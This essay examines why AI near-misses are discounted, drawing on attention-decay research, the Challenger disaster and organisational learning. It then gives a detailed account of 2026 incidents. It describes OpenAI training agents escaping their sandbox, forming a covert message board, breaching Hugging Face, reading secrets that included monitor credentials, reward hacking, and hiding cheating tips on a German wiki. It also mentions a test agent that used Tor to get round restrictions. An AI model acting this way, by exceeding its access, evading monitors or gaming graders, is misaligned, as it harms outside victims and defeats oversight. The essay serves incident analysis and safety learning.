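The attention that follows a disaster can also lead to the wrong policy change. The emergency response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 had gone reasonably well in New York and at the Pentagon, but Congress still moved the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security. The government focused more on terrorism and less on limiting the damage of floods and storms in advance. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that this badly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

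FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks, as Birkland acknowledges, and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 might have overwhelmed any agency. But the case is a reason not to treat a large political response as proof that anyone drew the right lesson. Birkland also points out that the attacks added little information about the risk of terrorism, although they transformed the public's view of it. Digital Spirits makes a similar point about the AI break-ins of July 2026, which surprised officials even though earlier cases had revealed most of the same abilities.

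### How fast talk fades

In 2019, Candia and colleagues published a model of how fast attention declines, a rate that neither Downs nor Kingdon gives. The model divides attention into two parts, one sustained by everyday talk and the other by lasting records such as articles and archives.

Call the attention from talk u and the attention from records v. Talk starts at N and records start at zero. Talk decays at rate p and also passes into records at rate r, so it shrinks at the combined rate p + r. Records gain what talk passes to them and decay at their own rate, q. In symbols:

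du/dt = −(p + r)u

dv/dt = ru − qv

Solving these and adding the two parts gives total attention at time t:

S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

The first term in the square brackets falls quickly, while the second falls slowly because q is much smaller than p. Attention therefore drops steeply at first and then levels off.

Suppose two hypothetical incidents both start at N = 100, with p = 0.30 and q = 0.005 per week. They differ only in r, the rate at which talk turns into records. The first has an r of 0.02 because few people write it up, and the second has an r of 0.10 because it gets into reports, databases and training courses.

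| Weeks since the incident | Attention left, r = 0.02 | Attention left, r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 | 40 |
| 26 | 6 | 22 |
| 52 | 5 | 20 |

After a month, the two incidents have similar amounts of attention. After half a year, the second has nearly four times as much as the first, and almost none of the attention to either comes from talk. Over time, a share r/(p + r) of the original talk passes into records, about 6% for the first incident and 25% for the second. If real incidents behave even roughly like this, writing one up in the first few weeks gives it the best chance of being remembered, because by week ten there is hardly any talk left to record.

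In the model, a record counts only to the extent that people pay attention to it. The Mythos Preview system card, for instance, was a permanent record of that AI's escape, but few people were likely to read it.

Candia and colleagues fitted the model to citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million US patents, and to online attention to songs, films and the biographies of athletes. It matched the data better than the two types of curve that earlier researchers had used, but none of the data was about incidents. The researchers measured time in years, and found that talk sustained interest in songs for about 5.6 years and in athletes for 20 to 30, far longer than a news story lasts. For the songs, films and athletes, they compared items of different ages at roughly the same moment rather than following each one as it aged.

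The weekly rates in the example are therefore questionable. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that a yearly model of this kind would not apply from day to day, and proposes a different one based on daily views of Wikipedia articles about significant events.

*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) comes closer to the timescale of a news story. It tracks mentions of public figures for 400 days after their deaths and also separates a quick burst from a lasting level, although its burst follows a different curve. The burst fell below the lasting level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter, and after about five weeks it made up only a quarter of the total. But public figures build their lasting level over a lifetime. A near-miss has no earlier fame, so attention to it could drop much closer to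 zero.

Bursts of attention have also been getting shorter. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) tracked the 50 most-used Twitter hashtags hour by hour, in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. In 2013 a hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours on average. By 2016 the average had fallen by about a third, to 11.9 hours. Hashtags peaked no higher than before, but they rose and fell faster. The researchers found a similar speeding-up in a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments.

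The researchers attribute this to topics competing for limited attention. A new topic grows because people imitate one another, until the amount of material about it wears out their interest and something newer takes over. When people produce and consume more content, each of these steps happens faster. A simple mathematical model reproduced the main patterns, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't rule out others.

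They found almost no acceleration in scientific citations or in visits to Wikipedia, which people use as a reference. Together with Candia's model, this suggests that talk is fading faster while records hold their value about as well as before. The two studies measured different things, so the combination is only suggestive, and the online data stop in 2018. If this is right, near-misses that depend on talk to stay in public attention now fade sooner than they used to.

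### Competition within AI news

The OECD monitor shows incidents shrinking as a share of AI news, which is consistent with this competition for attention. The share can fall even as the number of incident stories rises. If stories about incidents doubled while all AI stories tripled, the share would drop by a third. A reader might then see more incidents than before but find each one easier to forget among product launches, share prices and arguments about data centres.

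The monitor's trend is too broad to establish this for AI agents. By November 2026 the monitor held about 18,900 incidents and hazards, including 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and shopping scams that used deepfakes. A fall in the overall share could hide a rise in coverage of agents. The trend also can't show how long a story lasts. Measuring that would require counting the articles about each event week by week, which is probably possible with the monitor's data because it already groups articles that cover the same event.

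### Whether the storyteller matters

Digital Spirits suggests two equally important reasons why the break-ins of July 2026 got a response when earlier events hadn't. The break-ins made a good story, and this time the AI companies, which have authority on the subject, stressed that the events mattered.

Coverage of the essay's earlier cases fits this pattern. Anthropic published a separate report on GTG-1002, which was widely covered, but described the Mythos escape only in a system card, which was not. The accounts of JadePuffer and the Mexican breach, which got little notice, came mostly from lesser-known security firms.

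This explains government responses less well. GTG-1002 had an authoritative source and wide coverage, yet the US government did little. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to who reported them. People directed the GTG-1002 and Mexican attacks, whereas the models in July acted on their own. The Mythos escape had no outside victims. The Mexican breach had many, but they were not constituents of the American officials whose reaction the essay assessed.

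The Hugging Face breach offers a closer comparison because two companies announced the same event, Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July. The alarm that Kahn and Forlini describe in Washington came after OpenAI's statement, which favours the essay's argument. But OpenAI was also admitting that its own models had carried out the breach, which was news in itself, so the comparison can't separate the effect of OpenAI's authority from the effect of what it said.

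Kahn and Forlini note that many people suspect AI companies of issuing warnings to make their products seem powerful. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, saw some Bluesky users call the breach a marketing stunt. Others thought there was little to worry about because AI models have no intentions, or because these were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. The columnist calls the marketing theory ridiculous because OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for several days and law enforcement had become involved.

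Replies to a post on Bluesky are poor evidence of public opinion, but these look a lot like the avoidance in Downs's fourth stage. They came within about a week of the disclosure, while the story was still growing. For people who already distrust AI companies, an incident may become less believable the more those companies emphasize it.

Political timing probably explains at least as much as who told the story. When Anthropic reported GTG-1002 in November 2025, the Trump administration wanted as little AI regulation as possible. Kahn and Forlini trace a marked shift to April 2026, when Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In June the president invited developers to give the government access to models 30 days before release, and by mid-July the White House was reviewing a proposal for an industry standards body. OpenAI's disclosure therefore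 reached a government that was already worried and considering proposals, as Kingdon's model and Birkland's conditions would require.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, similarly told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not lead to regulation in isolation, but that it came only a few months after Mythos and the two together made the trend clearer. This account is compatible with the one in Digital Spirits, but they lead to different advice. A company can add emphasis on the day it discloses an incident, but a workable proposal takes longer and needs to be ready beforehand.

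### Concern after the headlines

People can stay worried about something after they stop reading about it, so a fall in coverage doesn't prove that concern has fallen too. A single poll taken after an incident can't show whether concern rose with the news and stayed high, or was just as high beforehand. A better test would ask people the same question before an incident, at the height of the coverage, and again after several months of little coverage.

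Poll results also depend on how the question is asked, because a question about AI puts AI in people's minds. When Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question about the country's most important problem, the answers fit Downs's expectations much better. The economy comes up year after year, while most other issues rise and fall. Someone can be sincerely worried about AI when a pollster mentions it and never think of it when deciding how to vote.

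Background concern of this kind may still matter, because it makes it less risky for politicians to act when they later have a reason to. Australia may be an example. In November 2026, according to the OECD monitor, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. Its powers would include imposing penalties and requiring companies to report incidents quickly. The announcement came five months after the breach, far longer than a typical burst of news lasts, although the public may not have learned of the breach until well after June.

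## Why organisations discount near-misses

Newspapers stop covering a near-miss when newer stories appear. The people who were there know far more about it than any reader, but they often stop paying attention to it too, because nothing broke. Some of them even feel safer than they did before.

### Lucky managers

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people discount near-misses, using students and NASA employees and contractors. Each participant rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or nearly failed but been saved by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and the manager of the failed mission significantly lower. If only luck separated the near-miss from the failure, those two managers deserved similar ratings. The NASA participants showed the same pattern, so working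 on space missions evidently doesn't protect people from the mistake.

In a second set of studies, students chose what a simulated rover should do each day. Their choices affected their payoffs, and they could consult estimates of wheel damage. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near-misses. Near-miss information made people more likely to take the riskier option.

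Dillon and Tinsley found that near-misses made a situation feel less dangerous without necessarily lowering people's estimate of the odds of failure. Taking the riskier option can be reasonable if the success of earlier missions suggests that the danger is smaller than it looked, but these people were acting on a feeling of safety that their own estimates didn't support.

How people interpret a near-miss strongly affects how they respond to the next danger. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared two interpretations of the same kind of event. People who saw a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and skipped precautions, while those who saw a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about household hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season,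 and deep-water oil drilling, among participants with varying levels of expertise.

A later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), gave a similar result. Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about an earlier near-miss that had done no damage. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard of no near-miss, or of one with obvious signs of harm. Their appetite for risk was unchanged, but they were more optimistic. It is less certain that an alarming near-miss makes people more careful than they would have been anyway, since it may only remove the false comfort that a harmless one gives.

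The same few researchers ran most of these experiments, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes an older study of the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who had escaped serious damage tended to expect little harm from later shocks. A survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, seems to point the other way. Of the 106 students who had a close call in the past year, 78% to 91% rated farm risks as high, depending on the risk. But students who do more dangerous work have both more close calls and more reason to worry. Also, somebody who has narrowly avoided being hit by a tractor is likely to think "that almost happened" without any prompting.

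People can also fail to recognise a near-miss. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* reports that only 33% of the 349 nurses surveyed identified one correctly. The most common wrong answer was "hazard", the term the OECD would use for it.

### When reassurance is reasonable

Someone who doesn't know how often a dangerous act ends in disaster learns something each time it ends safely. But a near-miss is evidence about both the rate f at which failures reach the last defence and the chance h that harm then follows. The risk on each run is f × h. A harmless escape should lower the estimate of h, but if the escape came as a surprise, it should also raise the estimate of f.

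Suppose a developer expects an AI agent to escape its sandbox once in 1,000 test runs, and holds that belief about as firmly as if it had watched 1,000 runs and seen one escape. It has no idea how likely an escape is to cause harm (h), so it starts from an average of one half. The risk of a harmful escape is then 1 in 2,000 per run. In the next 100 runs, one agent escapes and does no harm. The estimated chance of an escape (f) rises to 2 in 1,100, and h falls to one third by the standard rule for updating such a belief. The risk is now 1 in 1,650, about a fifth higher, even though the only escape observed was harmless.

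If the developer had expected one escape in every 100 runs, the same event would have left f unchanged and cut the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 300. Feeling reassured is therefore reasonable after a failure that people already expected at about that rate, but much harder to justify after one that the designers thought would hardly ever happen.

### Challenger and the acceptance of warnings

NASA had such an unexpected failure in November 1981, on the space shuttle's second flight. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to hold in hot gas. The designers had expected no gas to reach the rings, but after the flight engineers found that gas had eroded one of them.

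*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces what happened next. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. Because they also had the second ring as a backup, they judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. When later flights came back with damaged rings, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. After a very cold launch in January 1985, they found gas had got past a first ring. On a flight that April, a first ring failed to seal and gas damaged the second. NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

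On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the next day because freezing weather was forecast. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it so far. She found that people mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. NASA required engineers to document an anomaly and justify flying with it. They did so flight after flight, and the standard slipped without anyone needing to break a rule. Schedule pressure affected what seemed reasonable, and senior managers received less detail than the engineers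 had.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan emphasised culture when she should have emphasised power. The night before the launch supports his view, because Thiokol's engineers had not come to see the cold as normal. They advised against launching, and people with more authority overruled them. Vaughan's answer was that the engineers' case fell short of the standard of proof that NASA normally demanded. That helps explain why managers felt entitled to reject it, but not why the engineers suddenly had to prove that a launch was dangerous when they had previously had to prove that it was safe. Vaughan's account seems to explain the four years before that night better than the night itself.

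Hindsight is a more general problem for the idea of normalized deviance. Engineers constantly accept anomalies, and most never lead to an accident. After a disaster, investigators search the files and find warnings, but nobody makes a similar search after years of safe operation. Without that comparison, almost any accepted anomaly can look like normalized deviance after an accident.

People could, however, have checked at the time whether their reason for accepting the damage was still true. In 1982 NASA had reclassified the booster joint as having no dependable backup, because pressure could bend the joint enough to stop the second ring from sealing. Engineers and managers kept citing the second ring as a reason for confidence.

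### What long records show

NASA repeated the pattern with insulating foam. In 2002 a piece broke off as the shuttle Atlantis launched and damaged a booster. The mission continued, and NASA did little to investigate. Early the next year foam struck Columbia, which was lost with its crew of seven, and an investigation produced 29 recommendations. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Vinit Desai, who studies organisations, attributes the different responses to people classifying Atlantis's flight as a success and Columbia's as a failure. Foam had struck on at least seven launches before Columbia's, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

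Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, looked for the same tendency across the launch industry. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, gives their main figures. The study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. After a year, they also kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, knowledge from a failure would halve in about six years, and knowledge from a success in about eight months.

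The statistical method may account for much of those figures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a flaw in the usual approach, which predicts the next failure from running totals of past successes and failures. It lists Madsen and Desai among the studies that used a similar method. If launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, every group but the last is a run of successes followed by one failure, because a new group starts only after a failure. Within each group, the failure always comes after the successes have accumulated, so past successes appear to make failure more likely. Past failures then tend to appear to make failure less likely, which looks like learning.

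To test this, the researchers simulated sequences of 1,000 attempts in which each attempt had a 1% chance of failure and no learning took place. The usual method produced statistically significant results about half the time, instead of the expected 5%. With a corrected method and real data on liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failed operation made another more likely. They did not reanalyse the rocket launches, and the extra controls in a real study can reduce the bias. Still, the 89% and 34% figures shouldn't carry much weight until somebody repeats the analysis.

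*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) bears more directly on near-misses, using US airline records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of significant danger. The statistical objection could apply here too, since the study also relates an airline's later record to its earlier events. But such a bias should create apparent learning from both types of near-miss, and the study found it for only one. The study is probably the best evidence that the laboratory results also hold in real companies.

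The airline result is discouraging for AI, where the danger in a near-miss is often far from obvious. Two of the companies that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed anything. Recognition can improve, though. Madsen found that NASA catalogued near-misses better, and made more use of them, when its leaders acted on what they said about safety and stressed the importance of the project. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, found that even short messages from an organisation could make people judge near-misses more critically.

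Companies that learn from a serious failure may later forget what they learned. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error makes a company focus on safety at the expense of other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. Those goals still matter to the business, so attention drifts back to them. The researchers tested the idea on 146 drug companies, a third of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After their errors, these companies applied for far fewer patents and did more drug testing, according to Avnet's *Never Again…*, an account by one of the researchers. These measures show where the companies put their effort, but not whether their drugs became safer.

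Anthropic's transfer of product engineers to security work in the spring of 2026 looks like the first half of such a cycle. If Haunschild and colleagues are right, the risky period comes a year or two later, when the engineers have returned to product work and precautions seem mostly to slow work down.

### Somebody else's accident

A near-miss at another company is even easier to dismiss. People hear about an accident, look for ways in which the victims differ from themselves, and decide that it couldn't happen to them. Richard Cook and David Woods, who studied how complex systems fail and recover, called this habit "distancing through differencing" in 2006.

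*Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off*, a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, retells the case of a chemical fire at an American factory whose owner had already had a similar fire at a plant overseas. The American staff knew about the earlier fire but had decided it held no lessons for them, because they thought the overseas workers were less skilled, less motivated and less careful. After the American fire, workers from another shift in the same part of the factory blamed the lower skills of the shift on duty.

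The blog describes the same reaction to the PocketOS deletion, when many people online concluded that its founder, Jer Crane, was a fool. The more useful causes to identify were an over-powerful access key and Railway's instant deletion, which put even careful customers at risk. Readers who blamed the incident on Crane's supposed foolishness had no reason to check their own keys.

Some differences are real, and a company can't overhaul itself after every incident it reads about. Cook and Woods accept that every event is unique at some level of detail. A fair test is to name the difference and ask whether it would have stopped the accident. "Our agents run under an account that can't reach live data" passes this test, but "We're more careful than that" fails because the American factory workers believed that too.

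A single company can have this habit too. It may be why Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity tests in August 2026 but not the form-filling tests that produced the visa applications.

### The sceptics' case

Some people have better reasons than these for discounting an AI near-miss. The most careful objections were about the Hugging Face breach, and they deserve full consideration.

One objection is that the targets were easy. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers saw old techniques and weak defences in a breach OpenAI had called unprecedented. Besides Hugging Face, the models got into four accounts on four other services using credentials that people had left exposed. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that in several of these cases it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open".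 At Hugging Face, a single stolen credential gave high privileges on several systems. Over four and a half days, the agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and a quieter human intruder would have been harder to catch. Hugging Face's own tools recognised the activity as an attack, but nobody responded to the alarm in time.

Another argument for discounting the incident is that OpenAI's test setup caused the problem. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the company had told the model to hack, prompting it to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had also reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the model could do. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that OpenAI should have made up for the missing safeguards with strict network isolation, separate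 credentials, limits on computing resources, live monitoring and an automatic cut-off. On this view, the breach was a badly run experiment, and a business that doesn't run similar experiments has little to learn from it. The same could be said of Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

Critics also dislike the word "rogue". Techdirt says it treats software as if it were a person, which makes for good headlines but hinders understanding. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, told Straight Arrow that the word shifts the blame. A company that says its model went rogue doesn't have to say that it botched an experiment. Recorded Future says an organisation stays accountable for an agent's actions even when the agent chose them.

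Finally, alarm can be good for business. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He said anyone else who had committed felony hacking would have had lawyers write the press release. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, said both companies ended up looking good. OpenAI could show off a frighteningly capable product while presenting itself as responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration. Klingebiel thinks this kind of publicity also backfires by increasing hostility to AI and data centres.

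The sceptics' open-door description fits the outside accounts well. It fits OpenAI's sandbox less well, because the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The sceptics' complaint about the word "rogue" is also sound, and the marketing motive is plausible.

But most of these critics still think the breach mattered. Hutchins complained that OpenAI had been reckless, and Recorded Future insists it was no "harmless laboratory accident". An event shouldn't be forgotten because its cause was ordinary. An ambiguous phrase and a line missing from a chart were ordinary faults too, and they led to 92 deaths on Mount Weather. Ordinary faults may even deserve more attention, since other companies are likely to have them.

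### Which defence stopped the harm

A better way to decide which near-misses to discount is to ask what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. People can reasonably relax if a safeguard worked as its designers intended and will be there next time, but not if the harm was avoided because of luck, somebody's goodwill or the particular task the agent was doing. This test doesn't depend on what people call the model's behaviour or require guessing at a company's motives.

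At Hugging Face, every destructive command that the agent issued to cloud systems ran as a dry run, a setting that reports what a command would do without doing it. The Next Web treats this as a sign that the agent was seeking information rather than trying to cause damage. That seems right, but it is also worrying, because the agent had administrative access to live systems and the damage was limited by its task, which was to get a good score on a test. An agent with the same access and a different task might have run the commands for real.

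Railway restored PocketOS's data but had told an earlier customer that a similar loss was permanent, so PocketOS's recovery was mostly luck rather than a reliable defence.

| Event | What limited the harm | Would it hold again? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's threats to Seth Lazar, 2023 | The chatbot had no means of carrying them out | No, because agents can now act |
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Jason Lemkin recovered the data by hand | Not reliably, but Replit's agent can no longer change live data directly |
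| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Railway restored the data | Doubtful at the time; Railway's customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | The agents' task didn't call for destruction | No |
| Anthropic's research model, disclosed July 2026 | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Usually not, judging by reruns |
| UK institute's most serious test run, disclosed August 2026 | A network alert exposed the agent | Only if the next agent is as conspicuous |
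| Visa applications, disclosed October 2026 | The forms were incomplete and the State Department processed none | Perhaps, and little serious harm was likely |

Most of these events pass the test as near-misses that deserved a response. The UK institute's case is mixed. A safeguard worked, but the agent first triggered it by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get round restrictions on a code-sharing site. An agent that found a less suspicious route might have continued for longer. The visa applications are the weakest warning about catastrophe among the seven events, though they were good evidence that Anthropic's precautions didn't extend far enough.

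Both deletions remain warnings for a company that uses neither Replit nor Railway, because the safety of its data may depend on the same kind of luck.

Other events fail the test, and people can discount them. When a monitor blocks an agent's attempt to leave a sandbox before the attempt runs, and does so reliably in repeated trials, the defence is working. The attempt may still reveal something about the model, but it isn't evidence that outsiders were in danger. Sceptics are also right to dismiss stories about events that didn't happen. In June 2026, some readers took a report that Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US government systems to mean that AI had hacked the National Security Agency. Straight Arrow says it had not.

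When a near-miss involves an AI agent, investigators can often test whether a defence would hold again. Nobody could repeat the United flight to see how often the crew would notice the mountain, but Anthropic could rerun its research model. Without those reruns, a reader could fairly have taken the model's decision to stop as a sign of good training. A model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, but reruns are still far better than arguing about whether the near-miss was a success or a failure.

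Accounts of near-misses also depend on records that the developer holds, so readers may again suspect marketing. A company that wants to look responsible can choose which details to release. The Hugging Face breach is easier to judge than most because Hugging Face published its own reconstruction and METR, the independent evaluator, investigated without payment from OpenAI.

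## The warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A team noticed odd behaviour in late May, on-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June, and security staff repaired a compromised system on 5 July.

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which the company wrote knowing how events had turned out. The outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), didn't cover OpenAI's response, so there is little independent evidence about who knew what.

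### Late May: a team sees agents on the internet

That spring OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI intended many of the agents to work alone and offline, but they could fetch software from a service inside the company's network. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this service, asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login. Agents came to use the service as a message board, and by 26 May agents had found a flaw in it that gave them internet access.

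Around then an internal team saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which team this was, what the team concluded or whether it told anyone. The team could have asked for the training to stop or alerted the security staff, though it's unknown whether it had the authority to stop anything. The leaders who handled a related security incident almost six weeks later didn't know about the board.

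The sighting may have looked less alarming in May than it does now. AI models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, a behavior called reward hacking, which OpenAI treats as a common problem and constantly patches. A team used to agents looking up answers online might have treated this as another routine case, the first step in normalization of deviance.

### 27 June: the test continues

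On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, gained administrator control of the software service. The next day a monitoring tool flagged what looked like a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

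OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. It also doesn't say whether the staff knew about the May sighting or the agents' administrator access, or how many similar alerts they had handled. If they had already looked into fifty scans that month and found them all harmless, letting another continue would be easier to understand.

One plausible reason is that the agents were supposed to be hacking. A scan that would be alarming on an office network is normal in a hacking test, so the responders may have considered the matter settled once they found the source. That doesn't explain how staff handled the message board, because the agents weren't supposed to be in contact. The staff could have paused the run, or let it continue while someone investigated why separate agents were exchanging messages. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone investigated this.

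OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in two documents published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary for general readers, uses "should" instead of "could". Neither document identifies the signals.

### 5 July: a repair and a restart

The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that no person had authorised, and realised that the service had been seriously compromised. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had blocked the route to administrator access and told the software's developer about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

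As a response to a software flaw, this was quick and competent. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge didn't know the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Responders had found the board only eight days earlier. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. Early on 8 July agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon had started a new one.

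Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have helped prevent the breach only if people had used the pause to work out what the agents were doing and why. OpenAI halted its hacking tests for about two days in early July, and the breach still happened.

### The breach

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and kept extending their access until 13 July. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

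OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI could also have checked its own hacking tests then, but there is no record that anyone suspected them.

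At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the service's access rights. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't explain the five-and-a-half-hour delay, although its staff didn't know at first that ExploitGym had triggered the alert.

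On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. OpenAI publicly named its models the next day.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, it can reward cheating.

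The investigators found that training had rewarded agents for breaking into systems to complete their tasks. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded this too. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the breach. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply.

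Impossible tasks made this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they worked. METR found that within hours of the board's creation, the agents could produce the expected answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they expected it to check their method as well as their answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

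This evidence can't show how much of the breach was due to training. OpenAI saw the behaviour rise during a run but hasn't published a comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards. It says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Still, the mechanism is simple enough that a developer should act on it.

An early near-miss is therefore a training problem as well as a security one. Fixing a flaw removes one way out, but the model still tends to look for others. If the near-miss happens during training, every escape that earns a high score can strengthen that tendency while people decide what to do. The agents that built the July board had been trained while the first board and its internet access were still available. The people who saw the behaviour in May had reason to ask whether the grader was rewarding it, and whether to discard the training done since it began.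 Anthropic had done something similar in February, when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training.

### The German wiki

Meanwhile, other OpenAI agents were doing much the same thing in public. They used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, to exchange tips on cheating at their tasks and hiding their behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison dates their first posts to 24 May, the week of the internal team's sighting. A moderator began removing the spam on 2 June. In mid-June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and they created backup pages when the moderator deleted theirs. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

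The public learned of this episode only because outside researchers searched the internet for unauthorised agents in late August. In a Reuters report of 4 September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cited two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. It confirmed the episode the day after the report appeared.

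Some people at OpenAI may have known much earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, someone knew by 22 June, five days before the alert that on-call staff let pass. But Seetharaman and Satter place the employees' visits after the episode, which would fit a later discovery. OpenAI hasn't said when it found out.

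OpenAI's spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and wouldn't have belonged in a report on it. The particular agents may have been unrelated, but both groups had used someone else's website or service as a message board for cheating. Many of the wiki posts were about ordinary technical questions, which also weakens the argument that the breach was merely a by-product of hacking tests. Reuters later reported at least ten more affected sites. The man who hosts DseWiki said OpenAI had not been in touch, although the wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

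### What OpenAI has fixed

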